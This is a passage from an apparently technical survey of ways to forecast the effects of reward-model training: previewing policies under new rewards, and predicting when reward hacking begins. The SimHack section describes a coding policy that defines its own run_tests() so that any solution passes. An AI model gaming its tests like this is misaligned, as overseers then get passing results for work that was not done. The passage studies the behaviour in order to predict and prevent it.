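Each fraction is the factor by which training expert k on its own reward changed an answer's probability. For example, suppose the base model's odds of beginning an answer with "Sure" are 1 to 4. A friendly expert has odds of 1 to 1, four times as high, and a terse expert has odds of 1 to 9, or 4/9 as high. Weights of 0.5 mean taking the square root of each factor, so the combined odds are 1/4 × 2 × 2/3, or 1 to 3.

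To preview a new reward model, the user scores a few hundred to a few thousand sampled answers with it. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce those scores from the logarithms of the fractions, after subtracting each prompt's average. The program uses these weights to combine the experts' probabilities at every token, which produces answers without further training.

The method requires only text scores from the new reward model, but it requires next-token probabilities from the base model and every expert, not just samples from the base model. Someone must already have trained several policies from the base model, so the method suits a team that tries many rewards on it.

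#### When the new reward is a mixture of old ones

Hamidieh and colleagues trained experts from Qwen3-0.6B and compared the previews with policies they trained on the new rewards. For eight mixtures of four well-known reward models, the preview's gain in reward typically differed from the trained policy's gain by 5%. For 32 mixtures of simple text rules, such as rewards for varied vocabulary, the typical error was 28% when the method had to estimate the weights.

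One experiment measured mathematical ability, using two experts trained on mathematics problems, one to give correct answers and the other to give short ones. For three mixtures of these rewards, with the weights known, the preview came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy on MATH-500 and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single expert could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. The preview predicted the trade-off well, but because correctness was part of the reward, the test doesn't show whether the method can predict an ability that no reward measured.

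#### When the new reward is different

For rewards that are not mixtures of old ones, the regression itself gives a warning. Its coverage score is the share of the variation in the new scores that the experts can explain on prompts left out of the fit. To test it, Hamidieh and colleagues left out one expert at a time and predicted it from the others. They classed rewards as well covered if the score was above 0.3, or above the median for the public reward models, all of which fell below 0.3. The table gives the median share of the real gain in reward that the preview recovered:

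| Rewards | Training method | Well covered | Less covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text rules | GRPO | 55% | 22% |
| 20 text rules | DPO | 69% | 29% |
| 10 public reward models | PPO | 60% | 43% |

Coverage is useful for ranking new rewards against one set of experts, but previews can work even when coverage is low. With the four well-known reward models, coverage was close to zero, yet the previews recovered 56% to 83% of the gain because those reward models largely agree with one another.

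A more practical test used an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family as the target. A combination of five experts trained on smaller Skywork reward models recovered the full gain and was closer to the trained policy than a second training run with the same reward model was. All the Skywork reward models had learned from the same preference data, which must have made this easier. Nine experts trained on other groups' reward models recovered 60% of the gain, less than the 70% recovered by choosing the best of 16 answers.

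A preview can also predict the gain in reward better than it predicts the trained policy's behavior. When the experts had been trained with DPO on fixed answers, the previews matched much of the gain in reward, but for 19 of the 32 mixtures they behaved less like the trained policy than the base model did.

The preview can also be badly wrong, even when coverage is high, if the new reward model gives a very high score to a rare answer that never appears in the sample, such as the one-in-a-million terrible answer in the earlier example.

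#### Changes that may not depend on the reward

The preview is a working policy, so anyone could run it on an arithmetic test and check for a drop in accuracy before training. Hamidieh and colleagues consider changes in unrelated capabilities the most useful thing to preview, but they have not tested whether the method predicts unintended effects.

For each of the ten public reward models, Hamidieh and colleagues measured how well the other nine could reproduce its scores, and how well the other nine experts could reproduce the changes in its expert's probabilities. The median was 50% for the scores and 88% for the changes in probability, so the experts had more in common than the reward models used to train them. They suggest that reinforcement learning may move a base model in certain directions whatever the reward, that the base model may have only a few directions that are easy to strengthen,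 or that different rewards may share useful behaviours.

If the first explanation is right, part of the loss in capability would be the same for every reward model. A team could estimate that part by training the base model once on any reward, but not by inspecting the reward model. However, the experts were also trained on the same prompts, which may explain some of the similarity.

### Predicting when a policy will start to cheat

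For some failures, when they begin matters more than how large they are. In reward hacking, a policy earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function instead of doing the task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the training step at which at least half of a policy's answers exploit such a flaw.

The main experiment used 992 programming exercises. The prompt gives the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not its code. A policy can write its own run_tests() that accepts any solution, and the reward function will count that as a pass. A detector labels each answer as correct, hacking or other.

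The simulator keeps three probabilities for each exercise, one per label, rather than modeling the language model's weights. It estimates their starting values by sampling from the base model up to 1,024 times per exercise. At each simulated step, it draws labels at random for the exercises in the batch, then adjusts the probabilities for all exercises, because a policy that learns to cheat on one may cheat on others. Deng and colleagues learned the adjustment rules from ten real runs of Qwen3-0.6B and used them to simulate runs of the larger Qwen3-4B.

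The test covered eight training recipes that varied the learning rate, the order of the exercises and the number of answers per exercise, with ten real runs of each. The predicted median onset was wrong by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85. Predictions based on five real runs of the same recipe were wrong by 23.5% and had a rank correlation of 0.67, which shows how much the onset varies by chance.

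Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. The evaluation assigns the final step to any run in which hacking never becomes dominant, and this probably happened in both the real and the simulated runs for that recipe. Without it, the average error is 12.9%.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model, so the simulator uses less compute when a team wants to compare three or more recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four promising orders for the exercises. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later under those orders than under four standard ones.

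The base model's initial rate of hacking could not predict the onset alone. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach 50%, and the same policy reached it at very different times under different recipes. Since the reward function and the exercises stayed the same, someone who had found the flaw by reading the code would have known that hacking was possible but not when it would reach 50%.

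The method has narrow uses despite its accuracy. The small and large runs must share the same exercises and reward function, so the method cannot compare two reward models. It predicts only hacking that the detector recognises. Both language models came from the Qwen3 family. The reward was a program that checks code, so nobody knows whether the method would work for a learned reward model, where the exploitable flaws are harder to list.

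### Methods by the access they need

The table compares these forecasts with the main methods that need less access. Levels 1 and 2 use only the reward model, level 3 adds samples from the base model, and level 4 adds its weights or a short training run. Nobody has shown that any of these methods can predict the loss of a particular ability on tasks outside the training prompts.

| Access | Method | Quantity predicted | Tested accuracy |
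|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Internal directions and feature weights (Nadaf; Zhang and colleagues) | Which features raise the score | No test against a trained policy |
| Level 2 | Correlation of scores with length (Singhal and colleagues) | Direction of change in length | Correct for 3 of 3 reward models |
| Level 2 | Benchmark accuracy (Malik and colleagues) | Average test score with best-of-16 | Correlation 0.87, 113 reward models |
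| Level 2 | Benchmark accuracy (Malik and colleagues) | Average test score after PPO | Correlation 0.72, or 0.21 without the worst of 17 reward models |
| Level 2 | Varied right and wrong mathematics answers (Kim and colleagues) | How far proxy reward overstates gains | r² of 0.94 and 0.84, best of 16 designs |
| Level 3, with gold scores | Reward variance and accuracy (Razin and colleagues) | Gain in gold reward | Correlations from 0.29 to 0.94 in five experiments |
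| Level 3 | Share of problems solved in k attempts (Bansal and colleagues) | Mathematics results after training | The two generally rise together |
| Level 3 | Deletion prices and feature covariances (Wang and colleagues) | Changes in formatting and length | 50% explained; 30% for real replacements |
| Level 3 | Covariance with change in score (Wang and colleagues) | Changes in formatting and length | 82% explained; 66% for real replacements |
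| Level 3, with gold scores | Covariance with change in score (Wang and colleagues) | Ranking of edits by gap between proxy and gold reward | Correlation 0.94 early, −0.77 late |
| Level 4 | First 30 steps of training (Wang and colleagues) | The same ranking at step 200 | Correlation −0.77 |
| Level 4, plus policies trained on other rewards | Combining policies (Hamidieh and colleagues) | The policy under a new reward | 5% typical error in reward gain for mixtures of four reward models; 43% to 60% of the gain recovered for new public ones |
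| Level 3, plus ten smaller runs | Simulated training (Deng and colleagues) | Step at which hacking becomes dominant | 11.3% average error, rank correlation 0.85 |
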